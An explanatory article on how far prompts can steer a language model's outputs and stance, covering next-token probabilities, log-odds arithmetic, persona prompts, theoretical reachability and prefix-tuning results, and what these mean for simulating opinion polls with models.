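# Limits of Steering a Language Model's Outputs and Stance by Prompt

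## How a prompt shapes what a language model writes

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some opening words, it computes a probability for every word that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their replies this way. Each new word depends on all the words before it, so whoever writes the opening has a good deal of influence over the subject, tone and opinions of the rest. The opening text is called the prompt, or prefix, and steering means choosing a prompt to push the output towards a target.

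Steering a model by prompt costs almost nothing and takes no programming, so people use it for both modest and ambitious purposes. A company may just want a chatbot that stays polite. A pollster may tell a model to answer as a retired farmer from Ohio, record the answer, and repeat this with a thousand other descriptions instead of interviewing a thousand people. In both cases, the prompt changes how likely the model is to write each possible response.

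### Tokens, scores and dice

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English words are a single token, but words in other languages are split into more pieces. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution.

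For teaching purposes Jurafsky and Martin cut the vocabulary down to four words. After the opening "So long and thanks for", their numbers look like this:

| Next token | Score | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

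The column for temperature 1 shows the plain next-token distribution. Temperature is a setting outside the model. The program divides every score by it before applying softmax, so a low temperature increases the top token's lead and a high one reduces it. Most systems then sample, which means they pick a token at random according to the resulting probabilities. At temperature 1, they pick "all" 44% of the time and "that" 8% of the time. The alternative is greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, so the same prompt always returns the same text. It produces generic, repetitive prose, and few chatbots use it.

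Whichever token comes up joins the context for the next round. Once "all" is in place, the textbook's model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the chance that the continuation begins "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for a text of any length. With a prefix r in front, the product rule reads:

P(w₁ … wₙ | r) = P(w₁ | r) × P(w₂ | r, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | r, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

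Every factor is conditioned on the prefix, so a single instruction at the top can influence a whole page. From the second factor on, each is also conditioned on the words the model has already written.

A prompt changes the context, and with it the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to its scores. It does not change the weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets (Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them). The prompt's effect ends when the conversation does. Changing the next-token distribution by changing the preceding text, while the weights stay fixed, is called conditioning.

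### What a prefix adds

Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, a paper on controlling generated text, write the effect of a prefix as a difference in log-probabilities. For a candidate token x, a context c and a prefix r, it is:

d(x) = log P(x | r, c) − log P(x | c)

Adding d(x) to the old log-probability of each token gives the new distribution. d(x) is positive for tokens that fit the prefix, negative for tokens that clash with it, and close to zero for words like "and". Any shift between two such distributions can be written this way, so the formula describes the change without explaining it. It is still useful because it separates the starting distribution from the shift, and the prompt supplies only the shift.

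If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", a single number, d(yes) − d(no), describes the prefix's whole effect. The prefix adds this number to the log odds of "yes", log(P(yes)/P(no)).

In an invented example, a model answers "yes" to a question with probability 0.60, which corresponds to odds of 1.5 and log-odds of about 0.41. A prefix that adds 1.5 to the log-odds raises them to about 1.91, so the odds become 6.7 and the probability of "yes" about 0.87. This is a substantial increase, but about 13 answers in 100 are still "no".

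How much the same push changes the probability of "yes" depends on where that probability starts. It raises a probability of 0.05 to only 0.19, and one of 0.95 to 0.99. A prompt can therefore seem to have a strong effect on one question and a weak effect on another, even when its push is the same on both. No finite push makes an answer certain. Raising that 0.60 to 0.99 takes 4.2 units of log-odds, and raising it to 0.999 takes 6.5.

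The 13 in 100 also depends on how answers are sampled. At temperature 0.5 the log-odds double, and only about 2 answers in 100 are "no". Greedy decoding always gives "yes", with or without the prefix, because "yes" already had a probability of 0.60 without it. An experimenter who collects one greedy answer per question would therefore conclude that this prefix had no effect, but that a much weaker prefix, which moved "yes" from 0.45 to 0.55, completely determined the answer.

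Pei and colleagues give a rough idea of the size of real pushes for OPT-6.7B, an old model with no training in following instructions. When the model continued the first 32 tokens of positive film reviews, adding a prefix that announced a very negative text raised the share of negative continuations from 0.17 to 0.31. In the opposite direction, the share of positive continuations of negative reviews rose from 0.14 to 0.37. In log-odds, those are pushes of about 0.8 and 1.3, so the invented 1.5 is not unrealistic. When they doubled d before adding it, the shares reached 0.63 and 0.62, but the text became somewhat less fluent, and with multipliers above about 2.5 it tended to become incoherent. Newer models comply far more readily. In *IssueBench* (2025), a test of how models write about contested issues, requests for a negative text succeeded on 197 of 212 issues.

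In probability theory, the starting point is called the prior and the push is called the evidence. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) treat the log-odds of a behaviour as the sum of the prior log-odds, which the model has from training, and the evidence from the context. They filled prompts with up to 128 examples of a character answering yes/no questions and tracked the probability of an in-character answer. The probability followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, steeply around 0.5, and then levelling off. A steady rise in log-odds produces this shape when converted to probability, which cannot exceed 1, although the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. All three models they tested were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. "Belief" in the title means a probability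 of this kind, and the calculation does not require a model to hold an opinion.

Longer outputs are harder to control. In a second invented example, a model writes a 50-sentence essay, and each sentence keeps the requested stance with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The whole essay keeps it with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so roughly two essays in five contain a lapse. For nine essays in ten to have no lapse, each sentence would need to keep the stance with probability of about 0.998.

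That calculation's assumption of independence is weak, because a model conditions on its own earlier sentences as well as on the prompt. Suppose one essay in a hundred takes the wrong side throughout and the rest never lapse. Each sentence still has a 0.99 chance of being on the right side, but the share of essays with no lapse is also 0.99. If instead no essay has more than one lapse, the same chance per sentence gives a share of 0.50. The figure of 0.61 is near the low end of that range, and a real model could fall anywhere in it.

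### System prompts, persona prompts and post-training

In a chatbot, the operator usually puts a system prompt before the user's message, with instructions about role, tone and limits. The user normally never sees it. When someone asks Claude who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the model receives that one-line question after a system prompt that, as Jurafsky and Martin note, runs to thousands of tokens. Two products built on the same model can answer the same question differently because their system prompts differ.

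A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a described person or as a member of a group. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used one of the plainest, "pretend you are a U.S. voter". A persona prompt can go in the system prompt or the user's message, and in either place the model processes it like any other text that comes before its answer.

The tendencies a prompt has to overcome come from training, which has two phases. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. For example, when someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about gravity. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers train it further on instructions paired with good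 responses, on pairs of responses where people or other models have picked the better one, and on problems with checkable answers. This further training changes the model's weights, so it shifts the model's tendencies before anyone types a prompt. A model's default stance is the stance it expresses when the prompt asks for none. Steerability is how far and how reliably a prompt can move outputs towards a requested target.

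Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, argue that post-training leaves a strong pull towards the articulate, knowledgeable helper. For example, a model playing a six-year-old, when asked for the melting point of iron, replies that it is 1,538 degrees Celsius. Qwen-2.5-14B got 91% of maths problems right when told to play a student who is bad at maths, and 92.5% when told to play a good one. The pull varies between models, since Olmo-3.1-32B got 19% right as the bad student and 89% as the good one. To strengthen the persona, the researchers use a method related to the PREADD multiplier. They take the difference in scores between the custom system prompt and a default one, which they call the "persona delta", and add extra multiples of it. Adding two extra multiples lowered Qwen's bad student to 11%, but it also had the unintended effect of lowering the good student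 to 75.5%.

### Topic, wording, stance and consistency

A prompt may change an output's topic, its wording, the position it takes, and whether that position stays the same from one answer to the next. People who report that a prompt "worked" often mean only one of these.

Position is the hardest of them to define. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) defines stance as an author's position towards a specified target. It distinguishes stance from tone with the example of calling a policy "harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (2025) notes that the target can also be a person, a product or an idea. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) criticises most earlier studies for defining the term very broadly or not at all, and adds that a stance need not be explicit. These definitions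 were written with human authors in mind. For a language model, stance means the position that an output expresses, without implying that the model believes it.

Tone and vocabulary are easy to notice, so readers can mistake a change in them for a change in stance. A model playing an Ohio farmer may mention the weather and the price of diesel, then give the same answer on farm subsidies that it would have given without the persona.

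When a prompt changes the stance of a model's output, the model may only be following an instruction. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini, separates a prompt's topic from the task the user sets and the user's own stance. It argues that requests for writing help mostly measure compliance with an instruction. If a student asks for an essay against rent control and gets one, the essay doesn't reveal the model's default stance on rent control. On other tasks, replies still moved towards the user's stance, but only within limits that depended on how the model leaned on the topic. *IssueBench* likewise found that stronger default stances are harder to steer away from. Both results fit the picture of a prompt as a push added to a starting point, but they test it only indirectly because they concern the stance of finished texts.

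Measuring consistency requires more than one answer, and researchers collect the extra answers in different ways. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) runs each prompt five times and reports a contradiction rate, the proportion of prompts whose repeated answers cross the neutral midpoint. This is a demanding test. A hypothetical model that says "yes" with probability 0.87 would give the same answer all five times on only about half the prompts, so the test would count a well-steered model as contradicting itself on the other half.

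Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't show whether it has a consistent stance or just tends to agree, so *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reverses the question. Anyone with a settled view would give opposite answers to "Should men and women have the same rights?" and "Should men have more rights than women?" A model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked will say "yes" to both, even if each is asked five times. Testing a single phrasing therefore can't show whether a prefix that raises the odds of "yes" has changed the model's stance or only made it more agreeable.

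As a milder check, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reworded the instruction, replacing "pretend" with "imagine" and similar verbs, and measured how well each model's answers agreed across the wordings. Average agreement across 33 models was about 0.7 by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when every answer matches. The paper concludes that the ideological positions it recovers barely depend on the verb. That seems fair for a model's overall lean, but single answers are less stable. On two-way questions with an even split of answers, a kappa of 0.7 means that 15 answers in 100 change when the verb does.

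A prompt's control over an output is therefore a matter of degree, and has to be measured by how firmly the prompt fixes the topic, the wording or the stance, over how long a text, and across how many ways of asking. What readers can learn from the output about the people the model is imitating is a separate question. A prompt could make the model give the same answer as the Ohio farmer 99 times in 100, under every rewording, and real farmers in Ohio could still disagree with it.

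## Theory: which outputs a prompt can reach

Since 2023, several groups have tried to determine mathematically which outputs a prompt can produce at all, rather than how often it produces them. Their results seem to conflict. Some groups prove that the right prompt can make a network compute almost anything, while others prove that no prompt can make it do certain simple things. Most of this apparent conflict arises because the theorems assume different networks and different kinds of prompt. Few of these assumptions match a chatbot in use.

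### Reachable outputs

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) use terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how input signals steer a system such as an aircraft. They allow any prompt before a given text x₀ and assume greedy decoding, so each prompt leads to exactly one continuation. The reachable set of x₀ contains every output that the model itself generates for at least one prompt, which excludes text typed in the model's place.

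A model would be fully controllable if every output were reachable from every text. Nobody can check that, so the researchers define a weaker property called k-ε controllability. Take a collection of pairs, each consisting of a text x₀ and a desired output y, and write Rᵏ(x₀) for the outputs that prompts of at most k tokens can reach. The model is k-ε controllable on this collection if

P(y is not in Rᵏ(x₀)) ≤ ε

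In other words, short prompts fail on at most a fraction ε of the pairs.

They tested Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B, which are now several generations old. The texts were openings of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the prompts had at most 10 tokens. Across 5,000 openings, they could reach the token that actually came next in the article at least 97% of the time on all three models. This was the easiest target, since models often rank the true next token highly anyway. For 25 openings, they also tried each of the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely, and reached at least 85% of them. When they drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, the figure for Falcon-7B fell to 46%. Among the targets they did reach, unlikely tokens did not need longer prompts than likely ones. A prompt of four tokens or fewer was sometimes enough to move a token from the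 bottom of the ranking to the top.

These percentages are lower bounds, because failing to find a prompt doesn't prove that none exists. The researchers also accepted meaningless strings as prompts, so the results don't show which outputs a readable instruction can produce.

For a limit in the other direction, they analysed self-attention. This is the part of a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) that moves information between tokens. At each position, an attention layer takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens so far, with weights that add up to 1. A prompt adds more vectors to this average. Bhargava and colleagues prove that a desired output of the layer is out of reach if, at any position,

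‖Y⊥‖ > k × γ

Here Y⊥ is the part of the layer's original output, computed from x₀ alone, that lies at right angles to the desired output. The prompt has to cancel this part. γ limits how much one prompt token can cancel, and depends on the layer's weights, on x₀ and on how large the token vectors may be. Longer prompts can cancel more, so the bound rules out fewer outputs as k grows.

The theorem covers one attention layer on its own, and its target is an exact set of vectors. A deployed model has dozens of layers, and many different vectors lead to the same word. The bound therefore can't be used to identify sentences that a chatbot will never write.

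### From one token to a stance

Under greedy decoding, a token counts as reached when it ranks first, even if its probability is only 0.30. A chatbot that samples at temperature 1 would still choose a different token 70% of the time, so a model could be perfectly controllable in this sense and still be hard to steer in practice.

A stance also takes more than one token to express, since an answer that starts with "No" can continue with "except in most cases". Bhargava and colleagues leave longer outputs to future work, along with the question of how far a prompt can control the whole distribution of outputs. Counting shows that short prompts can't reach most long texts. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, or 2¹⁶, so there are 2¹⁶⁰ prompts of ten tokens and 2¹⁷⁶ possible outputs of eleven. With greedy decoding each prompt yields one output, so at most one output in 65,536 is reachable.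 However, nearly all of those outputs are gibberish, and many different essays argue against rent control, so the count doesn't show whether a prompt can reach a given stance, only that most exact wordings are out of reach.

Whether a prompt can produce the desired outputs also depends on how many questions it must work for. Bhargava and colleagues looked for a new prompt for every pair, whereas a persona prompt has to work for a whole questionnaire. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, show that with a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⱽ ways to assign a one-token reply to every one-token input, but only V one-token prompts, which can produce at most V of those assignments.

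The same counting argument is less restrictive for an opinion poll. Twenty yes/no questions allow 2²⁰ patterns of answers, about a million, and one-token prompts to Falcon can produce at most one in 16 of them. There are over four billion two-token prompts, more than enough to cover every pattern. With ten-token prompts, the patterns outnumber the prompts only once the poll reaches about 160 questions. A persona prompt of ordinary length is therefore long enough to encode any pattern of answers to an ordinary poll. Whether the network responds with that pattern depends on how it processes a prefix.

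### What a prefix does inside attention

Petrov and colleagues worked out what happens in a single attention layer when someone puts a prefix in front of a text. The prefix takes a share a of the attention weight, and the weight on every other token shrinks by the same factor:

new weight = old weight × (1 − a)

Suppose a word originally gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three words in the text. A prefix that takes half the attention reduces them to 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still gets twice as much as the second and six times as much as the third. For a prefix of one token, the layer's output becomes

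new output = a × v + (1 − a) × old output

where v is a vector that depends only on the prefix. The prefix thus pushes the output in a fixed direction, and the text affects only how hard. A longer prefix contributes a mixture of several such vectors. Retraining the weights has no such restriction, because it can change which words in the text get the most attention.

Petrov and colleagues used very small transformers to test what this means for learning. They used prefix-tuning, which trains vectors placed in front of the text at every layer and leaves the model's weights unchanged. These vectors need not correspond to any words, so they are more powerful than a text prompt. One transformer had learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Retraining its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but with a trained prefix its accuracy was 0%. Another transformer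 had been trained equally often on four tasks: ascending sort, descending sort, adding one and adding two. For this transformer, a prefix of a single vector picked out the requested task with at least 90% accuracy.

A larger model with the same four skills could also combine them. A prefix made it sort the digits and add one with 93% accuracy, although it had never done this in training. On a task that required counting repeated digits, the best prefix reached 1%. In a further comparison on this task, a small change to the weights reached 92%, while a prefix with the same number of adjustable values got 0%. The researchers conclude that a prefix can bring out and combine skills the model already has, but may fail to teach a new one. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a compatible conclusion from a Bayesian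 account of prompting, in which only changes to the weights can overcome some of the limits of prompting.

If this carries over to large models, it is fairly good news for steering by stance. Pretraining includes many arguments for and against well-known policies, so the prompt only has to select that kind of argument. The opinions of a small community that rarely writes online are harder to elicit, since the model may have learned nothing suitable for the prompt to select.

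It is uncertain whether these limits carry over to text prompts. The attention formula is exact for one layer with given inputs. With a text prompt, it guarantees unchanged relative attention weights only in the first layer, because the prompt alters the inputs to every later layer. Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix at one layer can change the relative weights in the next, and they leave open how far the limits apply to large models.

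Prefix-tuning works poorly on modern language models, and many researchers had blamed the fixed attention pattern. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examine this explanation in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*. They trained prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, removed the prefix's share from the attention weights in the last layer, and rescaled the rest. The attention pattern over the text had changed considerably. They also compared the internal values of Qwen's 18th layer with and without a prefix, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical representations. The score was 0.88 with a prefix of 16 vectors, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64. With a common method that retrains a small part of the weights instead, the score was 0.998.

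The trained prefixes changed a great deal inside the model but still performed badly. This is evidence against a rigid attention pattern as the reason they do badly in deep models, but it doesn't contradict the formula, which implies rigidity only within a single layer. The evidence is also thin, because the attention maps come from one example per dataset and the similarity scores measure the layer's representations, which Wang and colleagues treat as a stand-in for attention.

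Their own explanation is that the prefix and the text compete for the same attention. A prefix that is long compared with the text leaves the text little attention, and a short one has little effect on a long text. As evidence, they report that moving the prefix's contribution outside the shared average gave accuracy an average of 29.4 percentage points higher than ordinary prefix-tuning. But their replacement also has a more flexible trainable component, so the gain doesn't show that competition was the cause. These prefixes are trained vectors, and written instructions may behave differently.

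### Networks built to obey any prompt

Several theorems appear to show that there are no limits on the outputs a prompt can reach. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove that a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, by Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), has a similar result for functions from one sequence to another. *Ask, and it shall be given*, a 2025 conference paper, has the strongest result, a proof that one transformer of finite size can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt.

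Each of these proofs shows that a network exists whose weights make it treat the prompt as instructions, much as a computer runs a program. ChatGPT's weights come from training on text, and no theorem of this kind applies to them. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues prove in the same paper that the choice of weights matters. For a given one-layer transformer whose weights meet mild conditions, they construct small datasets that no prompt of any length can make it reproduce. This limit also applies to text prompts.

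The newest universality result, *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026), shows that a suitable soft prompt can make an attention layer with random weights approximate a broad class of smooth functions. A soft prompt is a series of freely chosen vectors used in place of words. The layer has learned nothing, so all the information about the function is in those vectors. A pollster who types "You are a retired farmer from Ohio" supplies almost none of the answers and relies on the model's training for the rest. Universality therefore gives no reason to expect that the persona will be accurate, or even that ordinary words can produce the required vectors.

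### Limits on text prompts

*On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*, a review from the end of 2025, still listed prompting for discrete functions, which map tokens to tokens, as a direction for future research. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study prompts made of ordinary tokens, which they call hard prompts. They define a task as a finite list of questions, each with one exact answer, and a single prompt has to work for all of them. They score a prompt by its loss, the average of −log P(answer | prompt, question), so a low loss means the model is likely to produce the exact answers.

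They first prove that finding the best text prompt is NP-hard. A method that always found it quickly could also quickly solve a large family of difficult puzzles, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The problem remains NP-hard even when the list has only one question and the model decodes greedily. The proof assumes a prompt of limited length and uses a transformer designed to encode one of the puzzles, so it describes the worst case. Prompts that work well may still be easy to find on real models, as they were for Bhargava and colleagues. If those computer scientists are right, the theorem rules out a fast general test for whether a suitable prompt exists. An engineer who has tried a hundred wordings without success can't be sure the model is incapable.

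Their second theorem is that text prompts of reasonable length cannot steer any fixed transformer to every possible set of answers. For some lists of questions, every transformer has answers that no prompt can get from it with a low enough loss, if the prompt's length is at most a polynomial in the length of the answers. The proof, which needs answers of unlimited length, shows that the model's outputs for two questions become more and more alike as the prompt grows. But when the length of answers is capped, Yu and colleagues prove that someone who knows the questions in advance can build a transformer that prompts can steer to any answers. Neither theorem settles what commercial chatbots can do, because their answers are capped but nobody built them around a known list of questions. Yu and colleagues see no contradiction with the universality results, which rely on soft prompts or on specially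 constructed networks.

The third result is that when the answer is much longer than the prompt, the average loss per token is almost the same with the prompt as without it. As the answer grows, the prompt becomes a smaller part of the context and has less direct effect on each new token. Even so, short requests for a negative text nearly always got one in the *IssueBench* tests, so this result doesn't rule out controlling a long essay with a one-line instruction.

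The theorem and the tests can both be right for two reasons. First, a small average effect per token can add up to a large effect on the whole text. If a prompt makes a particular 1,000-token essay 22,000 times as likely, the essay's log-probability rises by 10, which is only 0.01 per token. Second, the theorem compares the model's predictions with and without the prompt after the same partial answer. In use, the prompt also shapes the opening, and an essay that opens with three arguments against rent control will probably go on opposing it even if the original instruction has lost most of its direct influence.

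A very long prompt can make the answer almost independent of the question. If the prompt is long enough compared with the question and the answer, and it gets a certain answer to one question, it will get the same answer with nearly the same probability to any other question that has the same length and the same last token. Yu and colleagues call this the "Prompt Dominating Answer Phenomenon". The required length depends on the transformer, and the constant in the proof grows exponentially with the size of the attention scores. Chatbots with system prompts of thousands of tokens routinely give different answers to different one-line questions, so the required length for those models must be well above that.

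Prompts whose length is proportional to that of the answer fall between the two extremes. Yu and colleagues prove that, for some transformers and tasks, such prompts avoid both problems. They also ran a small experiment on 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools. The table shows how many problems each model solved on the first attempt.

| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
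|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short: a request for a strict step-by-step proof | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Medium: a hint for this problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| Long: the hints for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The experiment gives only weak support to a theory about prompt length. The researchers wrote the hints by condensing the correct answers, so the medium prompts gave away the main idea of each solution. The long prompts contained the same hints among 89 irrelevant ones and still did far better than no prompt. They led to mistakes when a model applied the hint for a different problem, which is not the same as ignoring the question. Oddly, the short request left all four totals exactly unchanged, and did so again when each model had ten attempts.

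A last theorem from the same paper applies to persona prompts, which people often choose by trying several wordings on a few questions and keeping the best. Yu and colleagues calculate how many test questions are needed to estimate a prompt's success rate on new ones. For ten-token prompts and a vocabulary the size of Falcon's, their formula gives about 96,000 questions for a margin of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. The number is so large because the estimate must hold even if someone picks the luckiest of all possible prompts after seeing the results. For a single prompt chosen beforehand, standard sampling theory gives fewer than 200. Both figures assume that the test questions are a random sample of the questions the prompt will later be used on, and a handful of items from an old opinion poll is rarely such a sample.

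## Theory: which distributions a prompt can produce

A pollster who replaces a thousand people with a language model needs the answers to come out in the right proportions and to fit together within each simulated person, so it isn't enough that some prompt can produce each answer. Genewein and colleagues base their view of the limits of prompting on a theory of how a well-trained predictor uses a prompt. They test the theory on coin flips, where the correct predictions are known exactly.

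### A weighted mixture of sources

Suppose a training set consists of sequences of coin flips. Each sequence comes from a new coin with its own probability of heads (its bias), which the network never sees. The network learns to predict each flip from the earlier ones. It gets the lowest average loss if it combines the predictions of all the coins, with the most weight on those that best fit the flips so far:

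P(next | text) = Σ P(source | text) × P(next | source, text)

P(source | text) ∝ P(source) × P(text | source)

The sum runs over every source in the training data, and becomes an integral when the sources form a continuous range, as coin biases do. The second line is Bayes' rule. P(source) is how common the source was in training, P(text | source) is how likely that source is to produce this text, and ∝ means the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Genewein and colleagues explain why a flexible enough, fully trained network will make almost exactly these predictions, although nobody programs the rule into it.

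Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues had already applied this idea to language in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). To continue a document well, a model has to infer from the opening what kind of document it is, and examples in a prompt trigger the same inference. In a language model, the "sources" are roughly the kinds of writer and document in the training text. A prompt shifts the weights towards the sources likely to have produced it. The likely sources of the phrase "a retired farmer from Ohio" include people who write about farmers as well as farmers.

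The most effective prompt may exaggerate the desired output. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) considers a predictor trained on two equally common coins, with 0.2 and 0.7 probabilities of heads. Each head in the prompt multiplies the odds of the 0.7 coin by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The best prompt for getting 70% heads is therefore all heads, since every tail is evidence for the wrong coin. After five heads, the 0.7 coin has a probability of 0.998. But if the training coins had covered all biases evenly, the same five heads would raise the predicted chance of another head to 0.86, above the 70% target. Whether an exaggerated prompt helps or harms depends on which other sources were in the training data, which users of commercial models rarely know.

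### When one prompt is enough

According to Genewein and colleagues, a single prompt can make an ideal predictor optimal if the target is a single source, and that source had some weight in training:

P_target(source) = 1 and P_training(source) > 0

A long enough prompt then moves nearly all the weight to that source. The test of this used a small transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, both trained on coins of all biases from 0 to 1. The target was a single coin with a bias of 0.2. Six trained vectors, used as a soft prompt, made both networks predict this coin optimally, but the best prompt of six actual flips did not.

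The arithmetic shows why six flips are too few. When training covers all biases evenly, the ideal prediction for heads is

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

Six tails give 0.125, and five tails with one head give 0.25. Neither equals 0.2, and six flips still leave a lot of weight on other biases. The condition guarantees only that some prompt will work, and that prompt may be long.

The condition can fail because the target is substantially new. A coin with a bias of 0.2137 isn't new in this sense, even if no training coin had exactly that bias, because the mixture already covers nearby biases. A machine that strictly alternates heads and tails is new, because every coin in the mixture produces independent flips. After any number of alternating flips, the predicted chance of heads is still about 0.5. This fits Petrov and colleagues' failure to teach a transformer new skills with a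 prefix.

It can also fail when the target mixes several sources, even if all of them are familiar from training.

### Two coins in a bag

Genewein and colleagues' second target is like picking one of two coins at random and flipping it repeatedly, where one coin lands heads with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. Half of all flips are heads, but after one head, the probability that the 0.8 coin was picked is 0.8, so the correct chance of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68.

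The table shows how close a prompt can bring a predictor trained evenly on all coin biases to the target, by giving the chance that the next flip is a head. Half of the target's flips are heads, so the obvious prompt is five heads and five tails.

| Flips seen after the prompt | Correct value | No prompt | Five heads and five tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
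| Two heads | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Five heads | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

The prompt gets the overall share of heads right but makes the other predictions worse. It shifts weight towards coins with a bias near 0.5, though the bag contains none, so one more head raises the prediction only to 7/13, or 0.54. The unprompted predictor starts out close to the correct values by luck, because biases spread evenly from 0 to 1 happen to vary about as much as a mix of 0.2 and 0.8. After five heads, its prediction is too high because its mixture includes coins with biases above 0.8.

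A longer balanced prompt would do worse. Genewein and colleagues show that after n flips the variance of the weights over the biases is at most 1/(4n), so the weights concentrate around a single bias as n grows. Even a short prompt can't produce peaks at both 0.2 and 0.8, because weights that start out uniform never have more than one peak, whatever the flips.

In the experiments, no prefix of six flips or six trained vectors (a soft prompt) made either network optimal on the two-coin target. Soft prompts did improve on the unprompted networks, but lengthening the prefix to 25 didn't help. Retraining all the weights made both networks optimal, and they remained optimal on sequences longer than the 50 flips used in retraining. LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, also made the transformer optimal, the only network it was used on. But a network retrained for two coins would do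 worse on the original range of coins, so its owner would have to keep a copy of the old weights.

The result depends heavily on the training data. If training had included only the two coins in the bag, a prompt of five heads and five tails would have left the two coins equally weighted and every prediction correct. Two separate peaks can also remain after a balanced prompt if the coin biases in training had a gap in the middle. Genewein and colleagues call such cases "rare and somewhat artificial". That description is fair for coins, but text on a polarised issue might well have such a gap.

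### From coins to a divided group

The following example about opinion polls is an inference from Genewein and colleagues' result, since they don't discuss polls. Suppose a group with two equal camps answers ten yes/no questions. On every question, members of one camp say "yes" with probability 0.8 and members of the other with probability 0.2. Each person is like a coin from the bag, and each answer is like a flip.

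A poll of this group finds 50% "yes" on every question. The shares of a group giving each answer to one question, taken by itself, are the marginal distribution. The poll also finds that someone who says "yes" to the first question has a 68% chance of saying "yes" to the second. The way answers to different questions go together is the correlation structure. A prompt can get the marginal distribution right on all ten questions and still get the correlation structure wrong, as these calculated figures show:

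| Respondents | "Yes" on each question | At least 8 of 10 answers the same | Exactly 5 "yes" and 5 "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real group | 50% | 68% | 3% |
| Simulated with the balanced prompt, all questions in one chat | 50% | 24% | 18% |
| Simulated with a new chat for each question | 50% | 11% | 25% |

Both simulations perfectly match the real group on each question taken separately. But the real group has almost no one in the middle, while in the last row a quarter of the simulated respondents split their answers evenly. That simulation would badly mislead anyone using it to count moderates or to find out whether opponents of rent control also oppose farm subsidies.

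The last row would look the same even if the model had learned the two camps perfectly. A new chat contains none of the earlier answers, so nothing in it shows which camp the simulated person belongs to. Putting all the questions in one chat helps only if the prompt gives substantial probability to both camps, so that the first few answers can determine the person's camp.

The pollster can avoid the problem by giving each respondent a separate persona. A program picks a camp at random, describes it in the prompt, and keeps that prompt for all ten questions. Each prompt then targets a single source, and the respondent stays in the same camp even across separate chats. Wenliang and colleagues propose a similar approach for coins, combining several predictors with a different prompt for each coin. They found that the best single prompt for a two-coin target matches only the average bias and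 helps only partly when the two biases are far apart.

This method needs the size of each camp, which the prompts don't supply. If the camps are split 70/30 but the pollster samples them 50/50, the simulation gives 50% "yes" when the true figure is 62%. A census can supply the mix of ages or regions, but only a survey of real people can measure the size of a camp defined by its opinions, so the pollster still has to do some of the interviewing that the simulation was supposed to replace.

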